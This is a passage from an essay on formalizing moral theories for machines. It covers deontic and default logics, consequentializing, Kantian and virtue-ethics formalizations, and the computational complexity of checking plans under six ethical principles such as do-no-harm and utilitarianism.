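*L* dominates *K* if this holds and the reverse does not. When an agent has finitely many choices, it ought to see to it that *A* if every undominated choice guarantees *A*. In the switch case, pulling leads to 4 and refraining to −4, so pulling dominates and the bystander ought to pull. This is a consequentialist verdict in a deontic logic, so the general claim that deontic logic does not suit consequentialism is false.

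Horty's theory is more cautious than ordinary utilitarianism. Suppose a doctor can give a safe drug, worth 5, or a risky one, worth 10 if it works and 0 if it fails. In the best outcome the doctor gives the risky drug, so in one sense it ought to be that she gives it. But neither choice dominates the other, so she has no obligation to choose one drug over the other. The theory does not use probabilities, which would often settle the choice.

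Deontic logic can also represent duties that have little to do with good results. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) describes two cyclists, Jade and Kai, riding towards each other in Britain, where the law requires both to keep left. They collide unless both keep left or both keep right. The outcomes can be scored in two ways.

| Outcome | Safety | Cyclists obeying the law |
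| --- | --- | --- |
| Both left | 1 | 2 |
| Jade left, Kai right | 0 | 1 |
| Jade right, Kai left | 0 | 1 |
| Both right | 1 | 0 |

Jade and Kai are cycling towards each other, and the law requires both to keep left. If outcomes are scored only by safety, neither side dominates, because Jade's best side depends on which side Kai takes. If the score is the number of cyclists obeying the law, left dominates for both, which gives the legal obligation, but a collision then scores higher than passing safely on the right. Any shared score that makes left dominant for both must rank each collision at least as high as that safe outcome. A score that reproduces the law in this way therefore doesn't measure how good the outcomes are.

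Lyon and van Berkel had previously shown how to turn Horty's models into equivalent ones that have no utilities and instead mark some choices as optimal for each agent. They welcome this because it makes automated proofs easier. The change also means that a reader can see that Jade ought to keep left, but not whether the reason is the law or someone's wellbeing.

These logics do favour some theories over others, depending on whether a theory allows obligations to conflict rather than on whether it is based on duties or consequences. Lyon and van Berkel require every agent to have at least one optimal choice, so an agent's obligations can never conflict. Their logic therefore cannot represent the Asimovian principle's verdict that both options in the trolley cases are forbidden. LogiKEy allows another kind of neutrality, since its users could keep the same framework and choose a different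 logic for each theory, including one that tolerates conflicts.

### Turning every theory into a ranking

Each theory has needed its own definition so far. Some philosophers think that one would be enough, because any plausible moral theory can become a ranking of outcomes. They call this *consequentializing*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* sets out a procedure for it, which works roughly as follows:

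1. Take a theory that is not consequentialist and collect its verdicts.
2. Count the act itself as part of its outcome, so that "a promise was broken" is a fact about how things turned out.
3. Rank the outcome of every permissible act above the outcomes of its impermissible alternatives.
4. Declare an act permissible if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome.

The result is a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. If this always works, a formalism that can express any ranking can express the verdicts of every plausible theory, so it is neutral in at least that sense.

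The footbridge case is easy to convert. The final state can record whether the agent pushed anyone, and a push can be given a value of −10. Pushing then has a total value of 4 − 10 = −6, which is worse than the −4 for refraining, so the utilitarian definition forbids it. But with fifty people on the track, pushing would total 39 and refraining −49, so the same penalty would be far too small to forbid pushing. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder, 2017) describes representing an absolute ban on lying by giving each agent's own lies infinite disvalue. The planning language allows only real numbers, so it can't express infinite disvalue, and no single penalty would work for every possible number of people.

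This conversion can be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Seth Lazar consequentializes his own deontological theory to apply decision theory when the facts are uncertain. An engineer whose planner can only maximize a score might do the same. But the conversion starts from the verdicts, so some other method must produce them. Before a program can penalize the push for using a man as a means, it has to determine that the push does so, and the ranking doesn't help it determine that.

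The argument also proves too much, because if matching verdicts is enough for neutrality, a formalism based on respect for humanity is as neutral as one based on rankings. A utilitarian could assume that an act respects humanity if and only if it maximizes pleasure. This move, called "Kantianizing" in the encyclopedia, would turn utilitarianism into a Kantian theory without changing its verdicts.

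### Theories that no ranking fits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, shows that some theories resist the procedure even if consequentialists may call anything they like good. He represents a theory's verdicts by a function *R*. For an agent *i* who must choose from a set of outcomes *A*, *R*ᵢ(*A*) is the set of permissible ones. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking such that the permissible outcomes are always the highest-ranked ones available. Brown proves that this is equivalent to three conditions:

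- *Agent neutrality*: *R*ᵢ(*A*) = *R*ⱼ(*A*) for any two agents *i* and *j*.
- *No moral dilemmas*: *R*ᵢ(*A*) is never empty.
- *Dominance*: if *x* is permissible and *y* is not when both are available, then *y* is never permissible when *x* is available. (This is different from Horty's dominance, which compares choices by their values.)

Common-sense morality violates agent neutrality. Many people think that Abe should keep his promise even if breaking it would stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. If Bert had to choose between the same two outcomes, he should choose the one in which he keeps his own promise. The usual reply is to give each agent a separate ranking of outcomes. Brown objects that there is then no single good that everyone ought to maximize. He may be right that this doesn't deserve the name "consequentialism", but a programmer can still easily give each robot its own ranking.

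Moral dilemmas are a greater difficulty. The Asimovian principle leaves the bystander without a permissible option, whereas a complete ranking of finitely many outcomes always has something at the top. One proposal is to let the ranking be circular, with *A* better than *B*, *B* better than *C* and *C* better than *A*. That works for three options, but the bystander has only two, and each would have to be better than the other. Another proposal is to leave some outcomes unranked and to permit only those at least as good as every alternative. Brown objects that this could make an act wrong even though nothing better was available. A third response, taken by the philosopher James Dreier, is to dismiss theories that contain dilemmas as implausible. That is a respectable view in ethics, but a formalism that builds it in is not neutral between rival theories.

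Theories that require only a good enough outcome violate dominance. For example, such a theory might permit any outcome whose total wellbeing is at least 80 percent of the best available total.

| Available totals | Lowest permissible total | Permissible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100 and 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100 and 80 |

No single ranking fits both rows. In the first row, 100 is permissible and 80 is not, so the ranking must place 100 above 80. In the second row, both are permissible, so it must rank them equally.

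A consequentialist might redescribe the options so that "80 when 120 was available" and "80 when it was not" become different outcomes. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List, 2017) shows why this succeeds only trivially, using the economist Amartya Sen's example of a polite dinner guest who may take any piece of cake except the biggest. The guest may take the medium piece when there are three sizes on the plate, but not when only the medium and small pieces are left. If every option includes its whole context, no option occurs twice, so some ranking will fit any list of verdicts, but only by restating them.

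### Keeping the reasons

Dietrich and List also object that a ranking, even where one exists, explains very little. If someone asks why pushing is wrong, the answer that refraining ranks higher raises the question of why it does. Dreier thinks that two theories with the same verdicts in every possible case differ only in notation, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. But a hospital that wants to know whether a robot rules out pushing as such or using people as means will not learn this from a ranking of outcomes. The difference matters as soon as someone revises a premise, for example by deciding that a gentle push is not bad in itself.

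Their alternative represents a theory by two things. A function *N* specifies which properties matter in a context, and a weighing relation ⊵ specifies which sets of properties are at least as weighty as which others. Write [*K*] for the options available in a context *K*, and *N*(*x*, *K*) for the properties of option *x* that matter there. The permissible options are

*R*(*K*) = {*x* in [*K*] : *N*(*x*, *K*) ⊵ *N*(*y*, *K*) for every *y* in [*K*]}.

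The format can handle cases that rankings cannot because it lets properties depend on the context. For the dinner guest, the property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer. For the 80 percent theory, it is having at least 80 percent of the wellbeing of every alternative. A strict theory of rights lists the rights that each option violates, and only the empty list can outweigh anything. If every option violates a right, none is permissible, so the theory can have dilemmas.

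The format can also distinguish principles that reach the same verdicts. The deontological and do-no-instrumental-harm principles both permit the pull and forbid the push, but the first forbids the push because it contains a bad act, and the second because it uses harm as a means. A single ranking of the four outcomes could fit both principles and would hide this difference.

This addresses the loss of reasons well and covers far more theories than rankings do, but it does not guarantee that the reasons are sensible. Dietrich and List point out that if any property is allowed, every possible set of verdicts has a representation, including one that permits an option because it is "option *x* in context *K*". The program that stores only the line "pull: permissible" would therefore have a representation too. Dietrich and List suggest excluding such far-fetched properties, but someone then has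 to decide which properties could matter morally, and rival theories also disagree about that.

### Taking sides in the model

The planning language already contains choices of this kind, such as the assumption that the values of facts add up. Brown notes that consequentialists can reject this assumption, as G. E. Moore did, because a whole may be worse than the sum of its parts. If a spectator enjoys watching the trolley kill someone and that pleasure is worth +1, the total goes up, although many people would think the pleasure makes the situation worse. A modeller can correct the total by adding a special fact for pleasure in another's death. So the language can express Moore's view, but only with work that a simple utilitarian doesn't have to do.

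Utilitarians can also object that only the final state counts, so an hour of agony that ends before the plan does has no effect on total utility. Lindner and colleagues are aware of this and leave it to the modeller to carry such facts forward into the final state. For the same reason, their do-no-harm principle allows a robot to injure someone as long as the injury heals before the plan ends.

The planning formalism serves deontologists less well than utilitarians. To apply the utilitarian definition, the program calculates and compares the results of each plan, but for the deontological definition it only looks up whether someone has labelled an action as bad, and it cannot derive the label itself. The deontological definition also rules out every plan that contains a bad action. If breaking a promise has a value of −1, no plan that includes it is permissible, even if it saves a life. The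 philosopher W. D. Ross thought that duties such as keeping promises and helping others have to be weighed against each other. Dyoub and colleagues describe programs for medical ethics that do this by giving duties weights and choosing the action with the greatest sum.

Some of this unevenness is harmless, because a modeller can add missing facts once someone notices they are missing. The uneven treatment of deontology is harder to fix. A utilitarian and a deontologist can both get their verdicts on the footbridge case from the same model, but the utilitarian's calculation extends to the next case, while the deontologist has to decide each new case first and then enter the answer as a label.

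## Theories that resist formalization: Kantian ethics, virtue ethics and particularism

Kant's ethics looks more promising than a list of labeled acts, because he offered a procedure for working out which acts are wrong. A program might follow this procedure without capturing what Kant meant by it, so formalizations should be judged by how faithful they are to his meaning.

A formalization is faithful if it gives the same verdicts as the theory for the same reasons, including in cases its designers did not consider. The ranking that gave pushing a fixed penalty fails this test. New cases matter because designers can adjust their formulas until the familiar examples come out right. The test also requires agreement on what the theory implies. Kant's readers often disagree about this, so a formalization of his ethics can at best be faithful to one interpretation.

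### The universal law test

The first version of Kant's moral rule concerns maxims, the principles on which people act, such as "I will falsely promise to repay a loan in order to get money". To test a maxim, the agent imagines a world in which everyone acts on it and asks whether she could will that world and still act on the maxim without contradiction, regardless of whether she would like to live there.

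Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here. Olson distinguishes three readings:

- *Logical*: the action becomes inconceivable. If everyone promised falsely, the practice of promising would disappear, and nobody could make a false promise.
- *Teleological*: the universalized maxim conflicts with a purpose that rational agents have by nature, such as happiness.
- *Practical*: the action no longer achieves its purpose. If everyone promised falsely, lenders would stop believing promises, and a false promise would bring in no money.

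The logical reading has trouble with violence, because killing remains possible however many people kill. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) discusses a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. On the practical reading, which the philosopher Christine Korsgaard defends, her maxim undermines itself, because if all mothers acted on it, her own mother might have killed her as an infant and she would not be alive to sleep. The verdict is right, but the explanation hardly mentions the children. Some people will think this is the wrong reason, and a program that faithfully implemented the practical reading would give the same one.

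Whichever reading one chooses, a maxim about false promises becomes contradictory only with added facts about how lenders behave. Powers (2005), in *Deontological Machine Ethics*, warned that a simple consistency test might therefore be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. He also suspected that the reasoning might be non-monotonic, so that a new fact could overturn an earlier conclusion. In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2011) considered building the test with plain deduction, commonsense reasoning with exceptions, or a logic similar to belief revision.

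Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, bring in the missing facts through what an agent can rationally believe. They treat an action as a plan with reasons *C* and an act *A*. Agent *a*'s plan passes only if

◇P(*C*(*a*) ∧ *A*(*a*) ∧ ∀*x* (*C*(*x*) ⇒ *A*(*x*))).

P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means that *a* can rationally believe what follows. In Hooker and Kim's example, a shopper steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would lock up its watches, and he could no longer get away with it. The plan therefore fails for a reason close to Kant's. But the logic does not derive how the shop would react. Hooker and Kim leave it to the programmer to judge what it is rational to believe.

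### Treating people as means

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, formalize a different version of Kant's rule, that one must never treat people merely as means but always also as ends. On their definition, an action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none does so negatively. They define treating someone as a means in two ways:

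- *Reading 1*: the action, or something it causes, affects the person and helps bring about a goal.
- *Reading 2*: the action has any direct consequence that affects the person.

In Lindner and Bentzen's formalization, an action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. The modeller can choose between two readings of "treated as a means". In the switch case, Reading 1 permits pulling the switch because the one man's death does nothing to save the five, so he is not treated as a means. Reading 2 forbids it because his death is a direct consequence of the action, which makes him a means, and none of the bystander's goals benefits him, so he is not treated as an end.

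Some of the definition's verdicts are distinctively Kantian. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers only because Celia will be happy to see Alice happy. Everyone benefits, so a utilitarian would have no objection, but the definition forbids it because Alice's happiness is not one of Bob's goals. If it were, giving the flowers would be permissible. But the definition also requires a taxi passenger to have the driver's earnings among her goals, which seems too demanding. Many Kantians would say that the driver's free agreement to the trip is enough, but the model doesn't represent consent.

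The model of a false promise produces the right verdict with even less of Kant's reasoning. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money forever. The formulas represent an act called *borrow*, Bob's keeping the money, and the good and bad effects on Bob and Alice. They include no promise or deception, so renaming the act *steal* would leave the derivation unchanged.

Whether the model permits suicide depends on which goals the modeller lists. Kant condemned killing oneself to escape pain. In the model, Bob's goal is to be dead, which does not benefit him because he no longer exists, so the action treats him as a means and not as an end. But Lindner and Bentzen describe Bob as wanting relief from pain. If a modeller listed relief as his goal and marked it as good for him, the definition would permit the suicide, just as it permits Bob to amputate his leg to survive.

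Lindner and Bentzen also tried two of Kant's cases that their definition does not cover. In the first, the definition permits Bob to let Alice drown, since he doesn't use her for anything. They therefore added a rule that, among permissible actions, one should choose an action whose goals benefit the most people. In the second, a talented man prefers to be lazy, which Kant thought wrong but neither the definition nor the added rule forbids. They could have obtained Kant's verdict by adding people who would enjoy the man's art, but they declined because Kant considered developing one's talents a duty to oneself. That choice is faithful to Kant, although they say that interpreting him correctly is not their goal.

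### A proof that lying is wrong

Singh aimed to formalize Kant's universal law test faithfully, adding its practical reading to a deontic logic in Isabelle/HOL. Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness, drawn from moral intuition and writing on Kant. They check, for example, that obligations never contradict each other and that the system can prohibit acts such as murder. Singh's formalization passed all eight, an older one by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the deontic logic alone passed none.

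Other researchers should copy Singh's practice of writing down in advance what a theory implies. But Singh ran these tests while building the system, so they don't show how it handles new cases. None of them checks whether the system permits a harmless act, and the printed definitions appear to forbid every maxim (circumstances *C*, an act *A* and a goal *G*) they apply to.

1. Singh applies the universal law test only to well-formed maxims. This is meant to exclude maxims such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". As printed, a maxim is well-formed if "if *C*, then *G*" and "if *C*, then the agent does *A*" are both false in every possible world.
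2. Such a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So in every world the circumstances hold and the agent does not do *A*.
3. Willing the maxim means doing *A* whenever *C* holds. So the agent does not will it, and it is false that everyone does.
4. A maxim fails the test if the following conditional is true: if everyone wills it, it is ineffective. Since the first part is false, the conditional is automatically true.

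By this reasoning, the system would prohibit drinking water to quench one's thirst. The printed proof that lying is wrong is consistent with this diagnosis. It relies on the maxim being well-formed and the circumstances holding, but never uses the definition of a lie or the premise that people stop believing a statement if everyone lies about it. Singh presents that premise as central to the argument.

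Another proof concludes that joking is permissible. It also assumes a well-formed maxim, so the system should be able to prove that joking is prohibited too. The proof presumably works only because its premises contradict each other. Singh used Nitpick to confirm that the universal law axiom is consistent, but this check does not cover the premises added for each example.

Singh also derives that one may lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Korsgaard argues that the murderer is hiding his intentions, so the lie would still deceive him even if everyone told it. According to a comment beside the formal proof, the proof does not use the common-sense assumptions meant to represent her argument, so the system reaches her verdict without her reasons.

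The definition of a well-formed maxim is easy to repair by requiring the two conditionals to be false in some world instead of every world, though someone would have to prove the verdicts again. Writing a theory out in full lets readers find such mistakes. Theorem provers can also find gaps in the theory itself. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) reports that provers helped to reveal hidden issues in an argument by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who, like Kant, tried to derive morality from what every agent must accept.

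### A false promise in FULL

The main example of Olson's logic, FULL (Formula of the Universal Law Logic), concerns Karli, who wants money to travel and considers falsely promising her friend Jan that she will repay a loan. Her maxim is

*M* = For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli)).

To universalize it, the program replaces the names with variables. Everyone who wants travel money now makes a false promise to someone:

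UL(*M*) = ∀*a*₁ (Wills(*a*₁, HasTravelMoney(*a*₁)) → ∃*a*₂ Does(*a*₁, falsePromise(*a*₂))).

The maxim is impermissible if a contradiction follows from Karli's willing both *M* and UL(*M*). FULL assumes that rational agents never will something and its opposite, that they will whatever follows from what they will, and that an act done for a purpose is a cause of that purpose. The programmer also has to supply three facts by hand:

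- **B1**: Someone other than Karli wills to have travel money.
- **B2**: Promising to repay gets someone travel money only if the other person believes the promise.
- **B3**: People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

The derivation is then short.

1. Karli wills UL(*M*). By B1, someone else wants travel money, so she wills a world in which someone makes a false promise.
2. By B3, she wills a world in which nobody believes promises to repay.
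3. By B2, she wills that her false promise to Jan will not get her travel money.
4. By willing *M*, she also wills that it will.
5. This is a contradiction, so her maxim is impermissible.

As Olson intended, none of the three facts is a claim about what is right or wrong. But B3 is far too strong, because it implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. It also makes the universal law unnecessary, because Karli's own maxim implies that she makes a false promise, and B3 and B2 then lead to the contradiction even if no one else acts on the maxim. Kant's objection was about what would happen if everyone acted on it.

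Olson recognizes that the practice of promising survives occasional broken promises, and he plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". B3 could then become the claim that people stop believing promises when false ones are common. The argument would again require the universal law, and B1 would have to become the claim that many people want travel money.

In Olson's other two examples, the universal law does contribute to the verdict. In the first, Karli considers murdering Jan to get a job. The maxim defeats itself because, if everyone acted on it, another candidate would murder Karli. In the second, she considers never helping anyone, to have more leisure. The programmer supplies the facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody can live without help. If everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would help Karli and she would die, but she has to be alive to will anything.

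FULL classifies the contradiction about helping separately from the other two, as Kantians do. The maxims about promising and murder undermine their own purposes, so Karli has a strict duty not to act on either. The maxim about helping conflicts with something that all willing requires, so she has a looser duty to help some people sometimes. This distinction makes FULL more faithful to Kantian ethics than a system that only sorts acts into permissible and impermissible.

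The duty it derives has a strange purpose, though. FULL defines an act as obligatory for a purpose if omitting the act for that same purpose is impermissible. Since Karli may not refuse all help to others for the sake of leisure, the program's output is that she must help someone *for the sake of leisure*. Kant would agree that she must help, but not that leisure is the reason.

### Maxims described too narrowly

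People can sometimes get a bad maxim through the universal law test by describing it narrowly. Singh gives the example "When my name is John Doe, I will lie to get some easy money". So few people have that name that trust would survive if all of them lied. One could reply that the name is morally irrelevant, but, as Singh acknowledges, the program would then need a way to determine which circumstances are relevant.

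Hooker and Kim try to solve this problem by requiring an action plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasons. In their example, an ambulance driver uses the siren because he is late for an appointment with his boss and the traffic is heavy. This plan passes the test because such circumstances are rare. But if he would also use it when late to collect his children, his real reason is that it is important to be on time. If every ambulance driver acted on that reason, the city would start monitoring them, so the general plan fails.

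This works for a driver who describes his reasons selectively, but not for one who fears his boss and would never use the siren for any other reason. The second driver's narrow plan states his reasons accurately, so it passes, although his conduct is no better than the first driver's. Hooker and Kim also rely on people to find out what a driver would do in other situations.

FULL omits circumstances from maxims to avoid tailoring, and it replaces names with variables, so an agent can't narrow a maxim by calling himself John Doe. But the purpose can still make a maxim too narrow. Suppose Karli wants the money to attend her cousin's wedding in Lima. A programmer could write the wedding as a separate name, as in HasMoneyFor(karli, limaWedding), or as part of the predicate, as in HasLimaWeddingMoney(karli). FULL would replace the separate name with a variable but leave the predicate as it is.

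| How the programmer writes the wedding | Who makes false promises in the imagined world | Verdict with B3 as printed | Verdict if only common false promises destroy trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate name | Everyone who wants money for anything | impermissible | impermissible |
| Part of the predicate | Everyone who wants money for this wedding | impermissible | permissible |

The table assumes the programmer adapts B1 and B2 to the new purpose. With B3 as printed, FULL forbids the narrow maxim, but only because B3 makes one false promise enough to destroy all trust. With the more realistic fact, the verdict depends on a choice of notation that has no moral significance.

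A description can also omit morally relevant facts. Olson notes that "Karli destroys a collection of cells" is a true description of her murdering Jan. FULL might permit the maxim in this form, because the programmer's facts are about murder and nothing links them to destroying cells, so no contradiction follows. He concludes that his method reduces the need for people to encode moral intuitions but may not remove it, because choosing the right description probably requires moral judgment.

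### Virtue ethics

Virtue ethicists offer no comparable rule, so a formalization has to represent a virtuous person's character. Singh considers this harder than formalizing Kant because virtue ethicists disagree about which traits are virtues, what each one involves, and what feelings must accompany a virtuous act.

Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, avoid having to list the virtues. They start from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory that we learn what honesty is by looking at people we admire, much as we can learn the word "water" without knowing any chemistry. Their formalization has four parts:

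- *Admiration*: a learner admires another agent's action if it pleases the learner, who believes that its total utility is positive.
- *Exemplars*: an agent becomes an exemplar for the learner after causing admiration a set number of times.
- *Traits*: a trait links a kind of situation to a kind of action. The program infers it by generalizing, for example from honesty towards Jack and Jill to honesty towards everyone.
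- *Learning*: the learner adopts any trait that it believes an exemplar has.

They tested this in a simulated market, where a seller truthfully reports that one item is new and another is old. An observer watches, and the researchers tell the program that the observer considers the seller an exemplar. When someone then asks the observer about a third item, it answers truthfully. The prover took 3.6 seconds. Unlike most machine learning, this method needs only a few examples.

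However, the trait the observer learned is to state something if it believes it and stating it has positive utility. An honest person would tell a customer the truth even when doing so did no good on balance, which this trait does not require. Admiration also depends on utility, so consequences largely determine whom the learner imitates. Govindarajulu and colleagues criticize Thomas Hurka's formal account of virtue because nobody has shown that it differs from consequentialism. Their own account is open to the same criticism, and they leave the nature and source of the utilities to future research.

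The account also leaves out people's reasons for acting. It assigns the same trait to a trader who is honest only because inspectors are watching and to one who cares about her customers, provided they behave alike in the situations the learner sees. If an exemplar habitually interrupts people, the learner will copy that as well. The printed formula for a virtue would not prevent this, because it counts any trait that enough agents share as a virtue. The text requires those agents to be virtuous, but the formula omits this condition.

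Other researchers think that learning systems suit virtue ethics better. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022) argues that the lifelong effort to become more virtuous resembles continuous machine learning. Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons*, implemented core ideas of virtue ethics in simulated agents. Learning may be closer to how people develop character, but a learned disposition usually has no derivation that anyone can check.

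### Particularism and default rules

Particularists doubt that there are moral principles to formalize. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, argues that the same fact can be a reason for an act in one case, a reason against it in another, and no reason at all in a third. The pleasure an act gives someone usually counts in its favour, but if a spectator enjoys watching the death in a trolley case, that pleasure seems to count against the act. Dancy concludes that good moral judgment does not depend on principles.

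Horty responds to this argument in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), using default logic. A default is a rule that supports a conclusion unless something interferes. Suppose you have borrowed a book from Ann, and a program has three defaults:

- **D1**: If you borrowed a book from someone, return it to that person.
- **D2**: If that person stole the book from a library, ignore D1.
- **D3**: If someone stole the book from a library, return it to the library.

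Given only the fact that you borrowed the book, the program derives that you should return it to Ann. If we add that she stole it from a library, D2 removes D1, and D3 implies that you should take the book to the library. The fact that you borrowed it from Ann is now no reason to return it to her. Philosophers call this undercutting, as distinct from outweighing. If you instead needed the book for one more hour to save someone's life, you would still have a reason to return it to Ann, but your reason to keep it would be stronger.

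So a fixed set of general rules can treat the same fact as a reason in one case and not in another. For example, a further rule could count pleasure against an act when the pleasure comes from someone's suffering. In Horty's system, defaults can also determine which other defaults take priority. The system is a good answer to Dancy's argument as stated, because it shows that reasons can vary with context even if there are principles. In a later book, Horty uses default logic to develop two deontic logics that reflect different intuitions about moral conflicts.

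A particularist could accept all this and still deny that any finite list of defaults is complete. Plato imagined someone who borrows a weapon from a friend who then goes mad and asks for it back. If D1 applied to weapons as well as books, the program would recommend returning it, since neither of the other rules covers madness. The programmer could add another exception, but other unforeseen cases would remain, and the program would not detect that a rule was missing. Dancy would say that a sensible person can see that the weapon should not be returned without having a rule for it, so default logic models his claim about how reasons work but not his view of how people judge.

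If any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, as particularists hold, the colour of someone's shoelaces seems to have the same moral standing as cruelty. Some particularists reply that certain facts are reasons by default, which brings them closer to Horty. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most versions of this reply are implausible or don't solve the problem. The review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that it is easier to predict what follows from general principles than from particularist reasons. A machine faithful to particularism would therefore probably be harder to understand than one that used defaults, even if it judged unusual cases better.

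## How much computation each moral principle demands

Even a faithful formalization is of little use to a self-driving car if the program takes an hour to run. Stenseke and Balkenius point out in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* (2022) that both the choice of moral theory and how a programmer interprets it can greatly affect how long a decision takes.

### Time, memory and four classes of problem

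Computational complexity researchers measure running time in steps rather than seconds, because fast and slow computers go through the same steps when they run the same program. *Worst-case time* is the number of steps a program takes on the hardest input of a given size. *Worst-case memory* is the most storage it needs at any one moment. A program can reuse memory but not time, so it may need very little memory and still run for years. For example, a nine-digit counter needs hardly any memory but takes a billion steps to run through all its values.

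The most important factor is how fast the number of steps grows as the input gets larger. With an input of size *n* = 30, a program that takes *n*² steps (polynomial growth) finishes after 900, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps (exponential growth) needs about 1.07 billion. Computer scientists usually treat polynomial time as efficient, although Stenseke notes that this includes programs that take *n*¹⁰⁰ steps, which would be hopeless in practice.

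Four classes of yes-or-no question are enough to describe the results for the six principles:

- *P* contains the questions that a program can answer in polynomial time. "Is Anna on the guest list?" is one, since the program only has to read the list.
- *NP* contains the questions for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. An example is "Do some of these parcels weigh exactly 100 kilograms together?" Finding the right parcels may take very long, but anyone who is given them can add up the weights.
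- *co-NP* contains the questions for which every "no" has such evidence. "Is it impossible to make up exactly 100 kilograms from these parcels?" is in co-NP, because one selection that weighs 100 kilograms proves that the answer is no.
- *PSPACE* contains the questions that a program can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether a given Sokoban puzzle has a solution. In Sokoban, the player pushes crates around a warehouse onto marked squares, and the shortest solution may be far too long to write out.

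P lies inside both NP and co-NP, which both lie inside PSPACE. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

Most complexity theorists believe that the four classes are all different, but this is a conjecture. Whether P equals NP is one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems. If P equaled NP, co-NP would also equal P, and several of the hard moral problems below could be solved in polynomial time.

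### Checking a finished plan

For each of their six principles, Lindner and colleagues classify the problem of deciding whether a finished plan is permissible. The program receives the plan, its final state, and the planning task with its moral valuations.

| Principle | What the program has to examine | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deontological | The label of each action in the plan | polynomial time |
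| Do no harm | Every version of the plan with some actions skipped | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | Every version with the harmful effect deleted from some actions | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | The same, plus four quick checks | co-NP-complete |
| Asimovian | Every state the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarian | Every state the agent could have reached | PSPACE-complete |

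For a plan of 30 actions, the deontological check reads 30 labels. The do-no-harm check has to consider 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) versions of the plan, because the agent could have performed or skipped each action. The plan is impermissible if the harm disappears in any one of those versions. Anyone can confirm that a plan is impermissible by running one such version, so the problem is in co-NP. A robot that rejects a plan under do-no-harm can therefore give a short proof that it was right, but no known method gives a short proof for every plan it accepts.

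The check for instrumental harm is usually much easier than one would expect from the table. The program deletes a harmful effect only from actions that have that effect, so the number of versions of the plan it has to check depends on how many actions cause the same harm. In the footbridge case, only the push causes the man's death on the track, so there are two versions, one with his death and one without it. The count would reach 2³⁰ only if all 30 actions caused the same harm. Stenseke mentions that many hard problems are similar, in that their running time grows explosively with only one part of the input.

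The utilitarian check may also involve 2³⁰ possibilities, since 30 facts that can each be true or false give that many states. It is harder than the do-no-harm check because showing that a plan is not the best requires a better plan, which may be exponentially long. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 30 discs, for example, takes more than a billion moves. A program that follows such a plan only has to store the current state, and a standard theorem turns this into a search that needs only polynomial memory.

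Lindner and colleagues prove that the utilitarian check is as hard as planning. Their argument works for any planning problem. For example, a Sokoban puzzle could have no morally valuable positions but two added buttons, each of which produces something worth 1. One button always works, and the other works only when the puzzle is solved. A plan that presses only the button that always works ends with a value of 1. The only way to do better is to solve the puzzle and press both, for a value of 2. The plan is therefore permissible if and only if the puzzle has no solution, so a program that could quickly check utilitarian permissibility could also quickly tell which puzzles have solutions.

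The Asimovian check also requires planning, because for each harm in the final state, the program uses a planner to determine whether any plan would have avoided it.

None of this matters in the trolley cases. Each involves one useful action and two possible outcomes, so a computer can apply all six principles almost instantly.

### A proof that do-no-harm is hard

To show that the do-no-harm check is hard, Lindner and colleagues start from a famous NP-complete problem called 3SAT. It asks whether one can choose which variables are true and which are false so that every statement in a list holds. Each statement has three parts joined by "or". Two parts are enough to show how the proof works, so take the list

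(*p* or *q*) and (not *p* or not *q*),

which holds if exactly one of *p* and *q* is true. The proof turns this list into a plan. To give the harm a concrete form, suppose that a patient has no oxygen at the start, and that *p* and *q* are both false. The plan has six actions, in this order:

1. **P** makes *p* true.
2. **Q** makes *q* true.
3. **C₁** records whether "*p* or *q*" holds.
4. **C₂** records whether "not *p* or not *q*" holds.
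5. **G** reaches the agent's goal and also turns the oxygen on if both records are positive.
6. **B** turns the oxygen off.

The full plan ends with the oxygen off. Under do-no-harm, the plan is permissible only if the oxygen would still have been off no matter which actions the agent had skipped.

Skipping only **B** does not help the patient, because *p* and *q* are then both true, so the second statement fails and **G** leaves the oxygen off. Skipping only **P** doesn't help either, because **G** turns the oxygen on but **B** turns it off again. If the agent skips both **P** and **B**, only *q* is true, both statements hold, and the oxygen stays on. The plan is therefore impermissible, which a program that tested skipping only one action at a time would have missed.

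The same construction works for any list of statements. Skipping some of the actions that make variables true means choosing which variables are false, so the harm is avoidable if and only if some choice makes every statement true. Checking that the plan is permissible therefore means checking that no choice makes every statement true, which is a co-NP-complete problem.

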